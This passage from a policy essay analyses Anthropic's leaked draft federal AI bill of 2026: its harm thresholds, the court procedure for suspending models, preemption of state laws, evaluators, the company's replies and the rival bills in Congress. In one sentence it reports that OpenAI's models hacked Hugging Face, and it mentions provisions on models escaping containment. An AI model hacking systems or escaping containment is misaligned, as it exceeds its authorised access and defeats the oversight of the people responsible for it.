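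Anthropic's draft took its harm threshold from California's SB 53, which uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define the risks that a developer has to write about, so a high figure there means a shorter document. In the draft, the same figures decided whether the government could act at all, and setting them high would have left a dangerous model in use. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in July without causing harm on anything like that scale. To stop a similar model under the draft, officials would have had to show that a far worse incident was about to happen.

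The word "imminent" probably mattered even more than the figures, because the June framework had required only that the risk be significant. If testers found a 5% chance that a model would help someone release, within two years, a pathogen that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 500 deaths, ten times the threshold. But the Commerce Department would have trouble calling the danger imminent when nobody is known to be planning an attack and there probably won't be one. Most of the catastrophic risks that Anthropic describes are like this.

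### Who would have to go to court

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, Hashim reports. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

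Amodei's aviation analogy implies approval before release, since an aircraft manufacturer must satisfy the regulator before its planes can carry passengers. The draft would instead have allowed a release unless the government won a lawsuit. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a third option, in which the government could block a release and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Both this option and Anthropic's draft involve a court, but only Anthropic's would let people use the model while the case was pending. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies after release.

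Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. The administration had already cut off one of its models and blacklisted the company, and officials with the power to suspend a product can also use that power as a threat. Court review is the normal protection against such actions. But the need for protection does not explain why the judge should have to weigh only one side's losses, or give no deference to the outside experts Anthropic wanted the law to rely on. A fast temporary order followed by a full hearing would also have protected the company from an arbitrary shutdown.

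The draft also barred every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Hashim adds that it would have stopped state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order restricting a frontier model. That seems correct for state courts at least, because they would have lost a power without getting a new one in return.

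### Evaluators and state laws

The draft let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk had to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The Massachusetts proposal that Anthropic supports also lets developers pay evaluators, but the state attorney general would publish standards for them. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators. Anthropic's draft included neither standards nor licensing, which was a bigger problem than payment alone.

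Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He had made the same criticism of the Illinois law in July, but there he blamed the state government's limited capacity. The federal government has the capacity, and Amodei's essay had called for it to authorise and inspect evaluators four months earlier, but the draft left that safeguard out.

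The draft preserved state rules on child safety and civil rights but would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. In his June essay, Amodei had credited Anthropic with helping to pass all three. The draft would presumably also have displaced the independent evaluations in the Massachusetts bill, which Anthropic was supporting at the same time. A company can sensibly support a state law now and a better federal one later, but the federal draft was weaker than the Massachusetts bill on outside evaluation.

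The draft therefore did not meet the condition Anthropic had set in June. It overrode state laws even though it was weaker than the framework on evaluators, the grounds for stopping a model and the ability to adapt. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes the auditing of AI companies, argued that a law preempting many state safety rules should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Because the draft excluded the states and did not let the Commerce Department write standards, only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

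Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall but better in some respects, because it had good provisions on security inside AI companies and addressed models escaping containment and the automation of AI research. Frontier developers have technical knowledge of these subjects that legislators lack, so these provisions are the kind of contribution that the seat-at-the-table argument predicts.

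### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see what the framework might look like as a bill, and Anthropic had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. The text did not include everything the company hoped would become law.

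This explains the draft's omissions better than its contents. A first draft might well leave out a licensing scheme for evaluators, but somebody had to decide to write the clauses barring other agencies from acting and requiring the judge to consider the developer's losses. Mowshowitz also objected that a draft sent to Congress is a starting point for negotiation. Other companies will push for less, so a developer that wants a strong law has little reason to begin with a weak one.

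Cimino promised to revise the preemption language, which he called "not precise enough". The new version would make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut a model down. He said the existing text preserved state whistleblower laws and common-law liability, and favoured the states where it was ambiguous. He also said one reason for including preemption was that some members of Congress would not vote for an AI law that placed no limits on regulation.

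That last point is probably true, since Obernolte and Trahan had made the same trade. But they had offered licensed auditors and federal rule-making in exchange for much the same state laws, and Anthropic's draft offered less.

Cimino was less willing to change his position on blocking models. He thought the power was substantial and that courts should apply "a meaningful standard", though not one so high that nobody ever used the power. He compared the procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that the workplace safety law lets a court order an immediate halt without notifying the employer. He also thought the comparison understated the stakes, because a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo.

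Cimino added that the draft did not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. This is hard to reconcile with the clause that barred any other agency from suspending a model, unless another provision made an exception. If export controls did survive, the draft would not have protected Anthropic from a repeat of the Fable episode. The government could still have improvised with export controls, and it would also have gained a formal power to suspend models that was difficult to use.

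He defended the harm threshold as the one California used, but agreed it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz thought the figures had always been a compromise with industry, and that the summer's incidents had shifted the balance of power since California chose them.

### Amodei's statements in November and December

In a November essay, Amodei favoured a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules. This was incompatible with the leaked draft, which set a ceiling on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting requirements. It also left states more freedom than his position in June 2025, when he expected a national transparency standard to replace the state ones. If Anthropic holds to the November position, it will be asking for less protection from state law than at any time since it entered the federal debate.

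Amodei distanced himself from the text on 7 December. He said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach and that his team had exceeded the intended scope of the work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He acknowledged mistakes, including that the text was too broad on preemption. He also said that it was not quite a finished bill and that he had never read it.

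His account agrees with Cimino's about who asked for the text. It fits less well with the spokesperson's first statement, in October, which recommended the bill as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*). The explanation that the draft was the work of a team that had gone too far came only after the criticism.

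Amodei may well not have read the draft bill, since chief executives don't read everything their lobbyists send out. If so, it is less likely that he deliberately planned to weaken federal law. But Anthropic would then have shown legislators a text replacing three states' safety laws without its chief executive checking it against his own published conditions. Legislators have to judge the company by the text its staff give them rather than by his essay, because they vote on legislative text.

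### What the draft adds to the two charges

The draft is evidence against the entry-barrier charge. A company using federal testing to keep out competitors would want strict evaluators, a low threshold for blocking releases and a regulator that could act quickly. Anthropic's draft had self-certified evaluators, a high threshold and a slow procedure, which would have helped an open-weight rival as much as Anthropic. The June framework is closer to what critics such as David Sacks feared, because a rigorous test could stop an open-weight release, but Anthropic weakened the testing provisions when it turned the framework into a bill.

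The leaked draft is the strongest evidence so far for the dilution charge. With SB 53, nobody could show who had asked for the smaller fines or the removal of the audits. This time Anthropic certainly wrote the draft, and its text is specific enough to show how far it fell short of the company's own June framework. Hashim blamed Anthropic's business interests, while Mowshowitz thought the company was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

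Mowshowitz's explanation is more convincing because it fits the details. The clauses that departed furthest from the framework protected a developer from sudden or hostile action by officials, which Anthropic had just experienced. His explanation is also slightly more charitable than greed. But a law based on Anthropic's bad experience with one administration would still have made it harder to stop other developers' models.

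The episode was an attempt to weaken future regulation, which Anthropic partly withdrew. It does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because no law changed. The order of events still fits poorly with the seat-at-the-table argument. Congressional offices asked Anthropic for a text, which shows that it had the kind of access the argument describes. It used that access to offer a draft that its usual allies considered worse than the bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to revise the preemption clause after a leak let outside groups read it.

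### The bills in Congress

No federal law on frontier models had passed by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was the most developed proposal, but its sponsors were relatively junior members who, in Bullock's view, did not appear to have their party leaders' support. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. They discussed the power to block releases and a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, included a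 similar duty. The Senate bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

Those talks had stalled by late September. Cruz said his committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democratic draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and a framework from the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee for addressing catastrophic risks.

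Bullock found that parts of the Great American AI Act's transparency section came almost word for word from California's SB 53, and the draft also uses that law's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Anthropic had supported SB 53 and provided technical assistance on it, so some of the company's suggestions may have reached Congress that way. Nobody has identified which of the copied sentences, if any, came from Anthropic.

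No bill shows visible influence from the leaked draft. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, three months before the leak, and it differs from Anthropic's text on licensing and on blocking models. The Senate negotiators had published no text when Reuters described their plans in September, so outsiders could not compare their proposal with Anthropic's.

Anthropic's influence is more plausible in the case of the power to halt a dangerous model. In June, Anthropic said it was asking for more authority than any proposal in Congress then contained, and the FRONTIER Act included such a power a month later. The timing fits, and a frontier developer's request would have made the power easier to defend. But administration officials had already considered mandatory licensing before release, and in June the government withdrew Fable 5 without any law designed for the purpose. Members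 of Congress who wanted a proper procedure for such decisions could therefore have proposed one without Anthropic's suggestion.
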